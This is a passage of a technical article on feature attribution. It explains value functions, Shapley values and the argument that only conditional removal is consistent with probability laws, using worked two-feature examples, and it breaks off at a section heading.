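# Consistency as a Criterion for Choosing Value Functions in Feature Attribution

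## What is a value function, and why must one be chosen?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of inputs, or features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and number of open accounts, and returns a number, such as the probability of default. An attribution method divides the difference between that number and some reference level among the features. Much of the demand for such explanations comes from fields like medicine, fraud detection and credit scoring. The law adds to this demand. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) point out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that European data-protection rules can oblige developers to explain a model to the people it affects.

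Many of these methods work by removing features. To measure how much income mattered, for example, they compare the model's output with income to its output without it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 existing methods of this kind, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. The methods differ in how they remove features, in what they track as features are removed (the prediction or its error), and in how they combine the results into a score for each feature. Consistency bears on how to remove features, which is the hardest of these choices.

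### Removing a feature from a model

Most models need a value for every feature, so computing the output "without income" requires putting something in income's place. The replacement could be zero, the average income, a range of incomes drawn from other applicants, or incomes drawn only from applicants who resemble this one. Each of these is a *removal rule*, and they can give quite different results. Some older methods avoid this choice by training a separate model for every subset of features. But $d$ features require $2^d$ models, and the results then describe all those models rather than the one that made the prediction.

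Some notation makes the choice precise. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain and $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ the set of features. A *coalition* $S$ is any subset of $D$ whose values count as known. The known values are $x_S$, and $\bar{S}$ stands for the removed features. Covert and colleagues define a *subset function* as a rule $F(x, S)$ that ignores whatever is outside the coalition:

$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_S = x'_S .$$

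The removed values don't affect the output, so the notation $F(x_S)$ omits them. A *subset extension* of the model $f$ is a subset function that equals $f$ when no features are removed, so $F(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$.

These conditions are weak, but they exclude some methods in use. Blurring part of an image does not fully remove it, because large shapes such as mountains remain visible. LIME's procedure for tabular data also fails. To remove a categorical value, it draws a replacement from the feature's *other* possible values, so the result still depends on the value it was meant to remove.

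A *value function* $v$ assigns one number to each coalition. Methods that explain a prediction usually use $v(S) = F(x_S)$ with $x$ held fixed, though some use the model's loss instead. With twenty features, $v$ has more than a million values, which is too many to read, so the method needs a formula that condenses them.

### The Shapley value

The most popular formula comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and $v(S)$ is what coalition $S$ earns by itself. Feature $i$ receives

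$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \,\bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in value when $i$ joins $S$. The weight in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the features arrive in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change that feature $i$ makes on arrival. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

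$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a decision tree that outputs a disease risk of 80 for a patient who has both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20, and learning that a patient has one of the symptoms raises it to 40. Each symptom therefore adds 20 if it is learned first and 40 if it is learned second, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points between 20 and 80 among the symptoms, the even split was the most common answer.

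Shapley's case for the formula rests on four axioms.

- *Efficiency*: the attributions add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same amount.
- *Null player*: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if one game is a weighted sum of others, so are its attributions.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff satisfies all four axioms for every $v$. The axioms concern $v$, not the model $f$. A feature that $f$ never uses gets zero if removing it leaves $v$ unchanged, and the removal rule determines whether it does.

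### What the theorem leaves open

Shapley's theorem starts from a given value function $v$. This is reasonable in game theory, since a coalition of firms really does earn some amount. But a model has no predefined output for when half its inputs are missing, so someone has to define one.

The best-known application of the theorem to machine learning has the same limit. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved that only one attribution in a broad class has their three desired properties. They state this result "for a given simplified input mapping", which is the removal rule. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argued in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the axiomatic case for SHAP did not cover its choice of value function. They listed several methods that all use the Shapley formula but give different results,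 "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". The theorem does determine how to divide the credit once $v$ is chosen, so "meaningless" is too strong, but it does not narrow down the choice of $v$.

In the fever tree, the attributions depend on the choice of value function. If removing a symptom means averaging over patients, each symptom gets 30. If it means setting the symptom to "no", then $v$ is zero for every coalition except the full one, and each symptom gets 40. If it means substituting the value from a patient with a fever but no cough, all 80 points go to the cough. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same function, without the factor of 80, to show that changing the reference point can move the credit from an even split to a single feature. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid answers to different questions.

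### Three removal rules

Most of the argument in the literature is about three rules. *Conditional removal* averages the model over the removed features, given what is known:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \bigr].$$

*Marginal removal* also averages over the removed features, but draws them from their own joint distribution and pays no attention to the known values:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \bigr].$$

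*Baseline removal* plugs in fixed values $r$, such as zeros or means:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}}).$$

To remove the age of an applicant with a high income, conditional removal averages the model's output over the ages of applicants with that income. Marginal removal averages it over the ages of all applicants, and baseline removal substitutes a single age. Averaging baseline removal over baselines drawn at random from the data gives marginal removal.

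If the features are independent, the known values tell us nothing about the removed ones, and the conditional and marginal rules give the same result. The symptoms in the fever example are independent, so "averaging over patients" was unambiguous there, but real features are rarely independent. Marginal removal is also easier to use because it needs only a sample of past inputs to paste in, while conditional removal needs the distribution of the removed features given every possible set of known ones, which analysts seldom have.

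### How SHAP started the dispute

All three rules appear in Lundberg and Lee's paper, in a single chain of approximations. They define SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they assume that the features are independent, which replaces the conditional expectation with the marginal one. If the model is also linear, they can replace its average output over the removed features with its output at those features' average values, which is baseline removal with means. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose algorithm, stops at the marginal expectation, which Covert and colleagues describe as the default in the SHAP software. The definition and the code therefore use different value functions, which are equal when the features are independent.

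Researchers responded to the gap in opposite ways. Aas and colleagues treated it as an error. They warned that explanations could be very wrong when features are strongly dependent, even for a simple linear model, and they extended KernelSHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, thought that the code was right and the definition wrong. They reasoned that asking how an input affects a program's output means asking what happens when that input is set, and that setting it doesn't change the distribution of the other inputs. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP, and named the work of Aas and colleagues as an example. On this causal view, marginal removal is not an approximation. The attributions it produces are called *interventional*, while the conditional ones are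 called *observational*. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), a group that included both of SHAP's creators, then argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application.

Researchers remain split between the conditional and interventional value functions. The documentation of SHAP's explainer for tree models still bases SHAP values on conditional expectations. Yet when the user supplies background data, the explainer defaults to the interventional rule, for which the documentation cites Janzing and colleagues, who reject conditional expectations for this purpose. Recent papers also differ. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, call the conditional version standard and do not consider the marginal one, while *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) adopts the interventional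 one. Sarpong and Commey want authors to report their choice routinely, which would help readers but would not help authors decide which to use.

### A running example

A small example is enough to compare the rules. It has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each either 0 or 1, and a model that outputs a probability that an outcome $Y$ equals 1.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Probability of this input | Model output $f$ |
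|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The input to explain is $(1,1)$, where the model's output is 0.9.

Each feature equals 1 half the time, but when one is 1, the other is 1 with probability 0.8. This dependence makes conditional and marginal removal differ. All four inputs occur, so none of the model's outputs is for an impossible input. The features also interact in the model. Starting from $(0,0)$, switching on the first feature adds 0.4 to the output and switching on the second adds 0.2, but switching on both adds 0.8.

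Every subset extension gives $v(\{1,2\}) = 0.9$. The two-feature Shapley formula also needs $v(\varnothing)$, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$, which have to come from a removal rule.

### Other meanings of "consistency"

Covert and colleagues propose choosing the rule by requiring consistency with the laws of probability. Given a distribution over the inputs, the values $F(x_S)$ for every coalition and every input should be conditional probabilities or expectations from one joint distribution of inputs and outcome. They argue that only conditional removal meets this requirement. The word "consistency" already had two other uses in this literature.

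Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for a monotonicity axiom adapted from work by the economist H. Peyton Young in 1985. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. If the fever tree is changed to add 10 points of risk for any patient with a cough, the average risk becomes 25, and a patient with both symptoms scores 90. The Shapley value of cough rises from 30 to 35, which satisfies the axiom. An older technique, the Saabas method, follows the tree down from the root and credits each change in the expected output to the feature on which the tree splits. The altered tree splits on cough first, where the original split on fever, so the Saabas attribution for cough drops from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more. This is a defect in the Saabas method, but the axiom cannot help anyone choose between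 conditional and marginal removal, because it compares two models under the same removal rule and the Shapley formula satisfies it whatever that rule is.

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges on its target as the sample grows. Aas and colleagues use the word this way when they describe approximating Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions. This definition doesn't restrict what the target is. With enough background data, a sampling estimate of the marginal value function converges on that function, and a good estimate of the conditional value function converges on the conditional one. Both estimators are consistent, but they generally converge on different values when the features are dependent.

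## What does consistency require, and why does only the conditional expectation meet it?

Consistency, as Covert and colleagues define it, is a requirement on probabilities, so it applies to a model only if the model's outputs are probabilities or averages to begin with. For most models this is a fair description. Developers usually train a classifier by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest on average when the output equals the true probability of the outcome given the inputs. The usual penalty for regression models is squared error, which is smallest on average when the output equals the mean outcome for those inputs. Since a trained model only approximates these targets, Covert and colleagues write a classifier's output as

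$$f(x) = q(Y \mid X = x),$$

where the letter $q$ marks an estimate that may differ from the true probability $p(Y \mid X = x)$. They then propose to read the subset function in the same way:

$$F(x_S) = q(Y \mid X_S = x_S).$$

In the running example, $F(x_1 = 1)$ becomes the probability that $Y = 1$ when we know only that $X_1 = 1$. This second step is less secure than the first. Training gives us a reason to treat $f(x)$ as an estimated probability, but it normally uses complete inputs, so it doesn't determine what an output for incomplete inputs should mean.

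### Why the values constrain one another

When $X_1 = 1$, the model in the running example outputs 0.5 if $X_2 = 0$ and 0.9 if $X_2 = 1$. Someone who knows only that $X_1 = 1$ should therefore give a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. An answer of 0.95 would be absurd, since neither value of $X_2$ gives an output that high. Yet the definition of a subset extension allows 0.95, because it does not bound the output when a feature is missing.

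Where the answer should fall between 0.5 and 0.9 depends on how often $X_2$ equals 1 among cases with $X_1 = 1$, which is a property of the input distribution. A joint distribution over two binary features and a binary outcome assigns probabilities to eight combinations. These must add up to 1, so seven numbers determine the distribution. The input distribution supplies three of these numbers, and the model's four outputs supply the rest. $F$ has five more values, one for each value of each single feature and one for no features. If all of these come from the same joint distribution, the seven numbers determine them.

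Systems that produce many conditional probabilities can easily break this requirement. Masked language models, which fill in blanked-out words in a sentence, are an example. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) traces the problem partly to the same kind of count. These models can supply far more conditional probabilities than a joint distribution has free parameters, and those from trained models do conflict with each other.

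### The definition and the two propositions

Covert and colleagues call a subset function *consistent* with an input distribution $q(X)$ if its estimates obey two laws.

- *Countable additivity*: if the events $A_1, A_2, \dots$ cannot occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities.
- *Bayes rule*: $P(A \mid B) = P(A, B) / P(B)$.

Textbooks usually call the second law the definition of conditional probability and use "Bayes's theorem" for a result that follows from it. In practice, consistency means that we can calculate every $F(x_S)$ as the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_S = x_S$ from a single joint distribution $q(X, Y)$ whose marginal over inputs is $q(X)$. Consistency is therefore a property of the whole set of values. A single number such as 0.82 is consistent or inconsistent only in relation to the model, the input distribution and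 the other values of $F$.

Two results follow. Proposition 6 covers classifiers that estimate the probabilities of a discrete outcome. For any such model $f$ and any input distribution $q(X)$, exactly one subset extension is consistent with $q(X)$:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q(X_{\bar{S}} \mid X_S = x_S)}\bigl[ f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \bigr].$$

Proposition 7 gives the same formula for regression models that estimate a mean. When $q(X)$ is the data distribution $p(X)$, the formula is conditional removal.

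### The proof for classifiers

Suppose that $F$ is consistent with $q(X)$, and let $f(x)$ stand for the model's probability of one particular outcome $y$. We want to find $q(y \mid x_S)$ from the two things we have, $f$ and $q(X)$. Take discrete features first. The removed features must have some combination of values, and no two combinations can occur together, so additivity gives

$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} q(y, x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S).$$

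By the definition of conditional probability, each term is a ratio:

$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} \frac{q(y, x_S, x_{\bar{S}})}{q(x_S)}.$$

The same definition lets us split the numerator into the probability of the complete input and the probability of $y$ given that input. Because $F$ is a subset extension of $f$, the probability of $y$ given the complete input is the model's output:

$$q(y, x_S, x_{\bar{S}}) = q(x_S, x_{\bar{S}}) \, f(x_S, x_{\bar{S}}).$$

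Dividing $q(x_S, x_{\bar{S}})$ by $q(x_S)$ gives the probability of the removed values given the known ones. So

$$F(x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} f(x_S, x_{\bar{S}}) \, q(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S),$$

which is the average in Proposition 6. For continuous features, integrals and densities replace the sums and probabilities. With several possible outcomes, the same calculation applies to each of them, and the averaged probabilities still add up to 1.

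This shows that no other subset extension can be consistent, but we also need to know that this one is. The simplest way is to build the joint distribution. For a binary outcome, let

$$q(x, Y = 1) = q(x) f(x), \qquad q(x, Y = 0) = q(x)\bigl(1 - f(x)\bigr).$$

Neither quantity is negative, and for each input the two add up to $q(x)$, so the total over all inputs is 1. Dividing the first by $q(x)$ gives back $f(x)$. The two quantities therefore define a joint distribution with input distribution $q$ and model $f$, and the conditional probabilities we calculate from it are the values of $F$. These values cannot contradict one another because they all describe the same distribution.

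### The running example

With the data distribution as $q(X)$, the joint distribution for the running example is as follows.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Probability of this input | Model output $f$ | Probability of this input and $Y = 1$ | Probability of this input and $Y = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
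| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

To find $F(x_1 = 1)$, add the probabilities of $Y = 1$ in the last two rows and divide by the probability that $X_1 = 1$:

$$F(x_1 = 1) = \frac{0.05 + 0.36}{0.5} = 0.82.$$

The same method gives $F(x_1 = 0) = 0.14$, $F(x_2 = 1) = 0.78$ and $F(x_2 = 0) = 0.18$. With no features known, $F$ is the total probability of $Y = 1$, which is 0.48.

Suppose someone prefers $F(x_1 = 1) = 0.75$. Since $X_1 = 1$ half the time, the probability that $X_1 = 1$ and $Y = 1$ would have to be 0.375. But the table splits that event into two cases, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.36, which sum to 0.41. Changing $F(x_1 = 0)$ to 0.21 would bring the average of the two values back to 0.48, but the conflict with the model's outputs would remain.

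For the input $(1,1)$, applying the Shapley formula to the consistent values gives attributions of 0.23 for the first feature and 0.19 for the second, which add up to the rise from 0.48 to 0.9.

### Removing features in stages

Covert and colleagues complete their proof differently. Instead of building the joint distribution, they check that removing features in stages gives the same result as removing them all at once. Let $T$ be a group of features within the coalition $S$. If we already have $F(x_S)$ and now want to remove $T$ too, we average over the values of $T$, given what is still known:

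$$F(x_{S \setminus T}) = \sum_{x_T} F(x_{S \setminus T}, x_T) \, q(x_T \mid x_{S \setminus T}).$$

Each $F(x_S)$ in this sum is already an average over $X_{\bar{S}}$. The weights from the two stages multiply to give

$$q(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S) \, q(x_T \mid x_{S \setminus T}) = q(x_T, x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_{S \setminus T}),$$

and these are the weights we would have used if we had removed both groups together. This is the *tower property* of conditional expectations: averaging a more informed expectation over the extra information returns the less informed one. The order of removal does not matter either. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), a text on probabilistic inference, describes summing out variables as a "consistent" pattern of reasoning for this reason.

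The running example has two routes from full information to none. If we remove $X_2$ first and then $X_1$, the last step is

$$0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.14 = 0.48.$$

If we remove $X_1$ first, it is

$$0.5 \times 0.78 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.48.$$

Both agree with the direct calculation.

The tower property also implies that, before we learn a feature's value, the expected change in $F$ from learning it is zero. Suppose we know that $X_1 = 1$ and our estimated probability is 0.82. Learning $X_2$ will raise it by 0.08 with probability 0.8 or lower it by 0.32 with probability 0.2, and these changes cancel on average. If they did not, we could predict which way the new information would move the estimate on average, and we should already have moved it.

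### Regression constrains only the mean

A regression model outputs a single number for each input, so it does not specify a distribution for $Y$. For Proposition 7, Covert and colleagues assume that there are conditional distributions whose means are the values of $F$. The proof above applies to those distributions, and taking the mean of each side gives

$$F(x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} \Bigl( \sum_y y \, q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar{S}}) \Bigr) q(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} f(x_S, x_{\bar{S}}) \, q(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S).$$

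The inner sum is the mean outcome for a complete input, which is the model's output. $F$ depends on the outcome's distribution given that input only through this mean, so many joint distributions lead to the same $F$. In the simplest one, $Y$ always equals $f(X)$. Another adds noise with a mean of zero to $f(X)$.

Suppose a model predicts house prices, and the known features leave two equally likely predictions, \$300,000 and \$500,000. Then $F$ is \$400,000, whether houses sell for exactly the predicted price or for anything within \$100,000 of it. Consistency determines the average price but not the chance that the price exceeds \$450,000. This problem does not arise for a binary classifier, because the probability of $Y = 1$ determines the whole distribution.

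### How much the theorem settles

The propositions give one consistent subset extension for each input distribution, but they don't determine which distribution to use. If the two features in the running example agreed 60% of the time instead of 80%, $F(x_1 = 1)$ would be $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, even though the model had not changed. Covert and colleagues call the true data distribution "the natural choice", which it is if the aim is to say what the known features indicate about real cases. But their definition allows any $q(X)$, and some removal rules other than conditional removal are consistent with a distribution of their own.

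Even "the data distribution" can be ambiguous. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a lender usually sees repayment only for the accounts it opened. A model could be equally accurate for all applicants and for those the lender accepts. But the two groups could differ in how often, for example, a high income goes with a short credit history, and then removing the credit history would give different results in each group.

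Uniqueness also fails where $q(x_S) = 0$, because the formula for the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, and $F(x_S)$ can take any value without breaking either law. Any exact value of a continuous feature has probability zero, so the proof uses densities for such features and determines $F$ except on a set of inputs with total probability zero. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) accordingly limits its claim that the conditional value function is well defined to "almost sure" inputs under the data distribution. This seldom matters for applicants from the data, but it does for invented ones, such as a ten-year-old with twenty years of employment. If an analyst conditions on both facts, consistency places no limit on the value of $F$.

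Consistency also doesn't make a prediction correct, as Covert and colleagues acknowledge. The model's errors carry over to smaller coalitions, with weights that depend on $q(X)$. Suppose the true probability of $Y = 1$ at $(1,1)$ is 0.6, not 0.9, and the model is right about the other three inputs. The true probability given $X_1 = 1$ is then 0.58, but the consistent value is still 0.82. Even a model that outputs 0.5 for every input has a consistent extension, which is 0.5 for every coalition.

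The most important premise is that $F(x_S)$ is a probability of $Y$ given the known features. If we accept it, Proposition 6 is the law of total probability, which nobody in this dispute denies. The proof is sound, but it will not persuade someone who rejects conditional removal, because they can accept every step and still deny that $F(x_S)$ was meant to estimate $q(Y \mid X_S = x_S)$.

The Shapley formula subtracts $F(x_S)$ from $F(x_{S \cup \{i\}})$, and one of the values it uses is the model's full output. If that output is an estimated probability, it is reasonable to want the other values to be estimated probabilities too, so that each difference is a change in the same quantity. This is a good argument for the reading, but it is weaker for a hand-written scoring rule that does not estimate anything. Proposition 7 can still cover such a rule if we treat the score itself as the outcome,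 but the values then describe only the expected score.

The main alternative is to read $F(x_S)$ as the average output after someone sets the features in $S$, as Janzing and colleagues do. Under this reading, the values can conflict with the law of total probability without being wrong, because they are not meant to be conditional probabilities of $Y$. Covert and colleagues accept that other removal rules may be better for users who want to know how a model calculates its predictions.

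### Log-odds

Even for someone who accepts the reading, the theorem does not cover a common way of explaining classifiers. Many tools work with *log-odds* instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability $P$ are

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \log \frac{P}{1 - P},$$

which is 0 when $P$ is 0.5 and grows without limit as $P$ approaches 1. Log-odds suit additive explanations because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. They are also what popular tree-based classifiers such as XGBoost calculate internally before converting the result to a probability.

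Averaging log-odds and then converting the result to a probability generally does not give the average probability. Given $X_1 = 1$, the running example's model outputs 0.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.9 with probability 0.8. The log-odds are 0 and about 2.197, so their average is 1.758. This converts to a probability of about 0.853, while the consistent value is 0.82. The gap can be much larger. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability is 0.74, with log-odds of 1.05.

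For the input $(1,1)$, the two procedures compare as follows.

| Known features | Average probability, $F$ | Log-odds of $F$ | Average log-odds | Average log-odds as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | −0.080 | −0.085 | 0.479 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0.82 | 1.516 | 1.758 | 0.853 |
| $X_2 = 1$ | 0.78 | 1.266 | 1.588 | 0.830 |
| Both | 0.90 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0.900 |

The probabilities in the last column are inconsistent with each other. The corresponding figure for $X_1 = 0$ is 0.127, and its average with 0.853 is 0.490, not 0.479. No input distribution reconciles all the converted values with the model. The effect on the attributions is small here. On the log-odds scale, they are 1.26 and 1.01 if we average probabilities first, and 1.23 and 1.06 if we average log-odds.

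An analyst could defend the second procedure by treating the log-odds as the outcome of a regression, which makes averaging them consistent by Proposition 7. But the averages are expected log-odds, and converting them back to probabilities does not give the probability that $Y = 1$.

It is possible to have both log-odds and consistency by averaging the probabilities first and converting afterwards:

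$$v(S) = \operatorname{logit} F(x_S).$$

This fits the framework of Covert and colleagues, who allow a method to transform the output of $F$ before it calculates attributions. Sudjianto and Burakov use this value function to measure how much each part of a credit record changes the log-odds of default. They prove that the value function gives the right answer when the model's probabilities are correct and the removal is conditional.

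Software differs on the order. SHAP's documentation describes a KernelSHAP option that computes expectations in probability units and then reports attributions in log-odds. This is the right order, but KernelSHAP's standard removal rule is marginal. By default, SHAP's tree explainer explains probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests but log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM. Users can request probabilities instead, but only with the interventional rule, so changing this setting cannot produce conditional attributions for an XGBoost classifier's probabilities.

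The choice between log-odds and probability scales can also change which feature looks most important, even when the features are independent and conditional and marginal removal therefore give the same result. In SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a made-up model adds 1 to the log-odds when feature A is above 0 and 100 when feature B is above 1.5, which is rare. For an input where both features are 0, the log-odds attributions are −0.506 for A and −6.0 for B. The probability attributions are −0.113 for A and −0.027 for B, so the ranking reverses. Adding 100 would greatly increase the log-odds, but it could not raise the probability above 1. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found that the two scales ranked the important features differently. It noted that both are useful, since log-odds are the model's natural output and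 probabilities are often easier to communicate.

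## Which ways of removing features pass the test, and for which distribution?

Covert and colleagues checked the removal rules in their survey against their definition of consistency. A rule passes if it is consistent with at least one input distribution $q(X)$, even if that isn't the data distribution $p(X)$. The results for the main rules follow.

| Removal rule | What replaces the removed features | Consistent with |
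|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Values from the data, given the known ones | $p(X)$ |
| Marginal | Values from the data, taken together but ignoring the known ones | $p(X)$, if the features are independent |
| Product-of-marginals | Values from the data, taken separately for each feature | A distribution with independent features |
| Uniform | Values spread evenly over each feature's range | A distribution with independent features |
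| Baseline | Fixed values | A distribution with all its mass on the baseline |
| Tree-path | Averages over the branches of a decision tree | No distribution |
| Blurring | Smoothed pixels | Not a subset function |
| LIME for tabular data | Any value except the actual one | Not a subset function |

Conditional removal passes because it is the formula in Proposition 6 with $p(X)$ as $q(X)$. According to Covert and colleagues, several methods that train a model to handle missing features also pass, provided that training reaches its optimum. These methods estimate the conditional values.

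### The running example under each rule

The next table applies the rules to the running example. The last two columns are the Shapley attributions for the input $(1,1)$, where the model's output is 0.9.

| Removal rule | $F$(none) | $F(x_1{=}1)$ | $F(x_1{=}0)$ | $F(x_2{=}1)$ | $F(x_2{=}0)$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
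| Marginal | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Product-of-marginals | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Tree-path, splitting on $X_1$ first | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Tree-path, splitting on $X_2$ first | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Baseline $(0,0)$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Uniform removal has no row because each feature equals 1 half the time, so here it gives the same values as product-of-marginals removal.

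### Rules that are not subset functions

Blurring and LIME's rule for tabular data fail the test whatever the distribution, because their outputs still depend on the removed values. In the running example, each feature has only two values, so LIME's rule replaces a removed value with the other one. Removing $X_2$ at $(1,1)$ changes it to 0 and gives an output of 0.5, while removing it at $(1,0)$ changes it to 1 and gives 0.9. In both cases the only known value is $X_1 = 1$, and a joint distribution can give only one probability of $Y$ given that value. LIME's default treatment of continuous features has the same problem, because it divides the feature's range into bins and draws the replacement from a bin that does not contain the actual value.

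When pixels are removed by blurring, two images with the same sharp pixels can produce different outputs. Meaningful Perturbations and Extremal Perturbations use blurring to find the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. They can be useful for this, but we cannot read the classifier's outputs on the blurred images as probabilities given only the sharp pixels.

### Marginal removal

In the running example, no distribution fits the values that marginal removal produces. This result matters most because KernelSHAP uses marginal removal and interventional attributions depend on it.

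When $X_1 = 1$, the model outputs 0.5 or 0.9, depending on $X_2$. Marginal removal gives 0.70, which is halfway between them, so $q(X)$ would have to make both values of $X_2$ equally likely when $X_1 = 1$. The value for $X_1 = 0$ is 0.20, halfway between 0.1 and 0.3, so $X_2$ would have to be evenly split there too. The values for $X_2 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$ likewise require an even split of $X_1$. The only distribution that meets all four conditions gives each input a probability of 0.25. Under that distribution, the average output is

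$$\frac{0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.9}{4} = 0.45.$$

But marginal removal gives 0.48 when no features are known, because it then averages over real inputs.

A $q(X)$ that gives a feature value zero probability would remove some of these conditions but add a constraint on $F$(none). If $X_1 = 0$ never occurred, for example, $F(x_1 = 0)$ could be anything, but $X_1$ would always be 1, so $F$(none) would have to equal $F(x_1 = 1)$, which is 0.70. The same problem arises for each of the other three feature values.

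Writing the model as a formula shows where the gap of 0.03 comes from:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.4x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.2x_1x_2.$$

The average of $x_1x_2$ is 0.4 in the data, but it would be 0.25 if the features were independent. Multiplying the difference of 0.15 by the coefficient 0.2 gives 0.03. The failure therefore occurs only when the model has an interaction and the features are dependent in the data.

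Marginal removal would pass if the model had no interaction. The average output of a model that adds up a contribution from each feature depends only on how often each feature takes each value. For such a model, marginal removal is consistent with the distribution that keeps these frequencies and makes the features independent. It is still not consistent with $p(X)$. Without the last term of the formula, marginal removal would give $F(x_1 = 1) = 0.60$, while the conditional value would be 0.66. Aas and colleagues warned about this kind of case, in which the values obey the laws of probability but describe a population whose features are unrelated.

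### Why marginal removal needs independence

Marginal removal is consistent for *every* model only if the features are independent. To prove this for discrete features, we only need to find one model for which marginal removal is inconsistent whenever the features are dependent.

Consider a classifier whose outcome $Y$ is the complete input. Its classes are the possible combinations of feature values, and it gives probability 1 to the combination it receives. Let $F_a$ be the probability that it gives to the combination $a$. With no features known, marginal removal averages over the data, so

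$$F_a(\varnothing) = p(a).$$

If the values are consistent with some $q(X)$, the same quantity must equal $q(a)$ for every combination $a$, so $q(X)$ must be $p(X)$.

Now suppose that we know $x_S$, and let $a$ be a combination that agrees with $x_S$ and has the values $a_{\bar{S}}$ for the removed features. Marginal removal ignores $x_S$ when it fills in these features, so it gives

$$F_a(x_S) = p(a_{\bar{S}}).$$

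Consistency with $p(X)$ requires

$$F_a(x_S) = p(a_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S).$$

The two are equal for all values only if the removed features are independent of the known ones. Since this must hold for every coalition, each feature must be independent of all the others together, so the joint distribution is the product of the features' individual distributions.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that marginal and conditional removal are the same when the features are independent, so marginal removal then passes the test for $p(X)$ with any model.

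The classifier in this proof is artificial, but the running example shows that ordinary models can fail too. The proof also holds when $q(X)$ varies from model to model, so choosing a convenient distribution for each model would not help.

### Product-of-marginals and uniform removal

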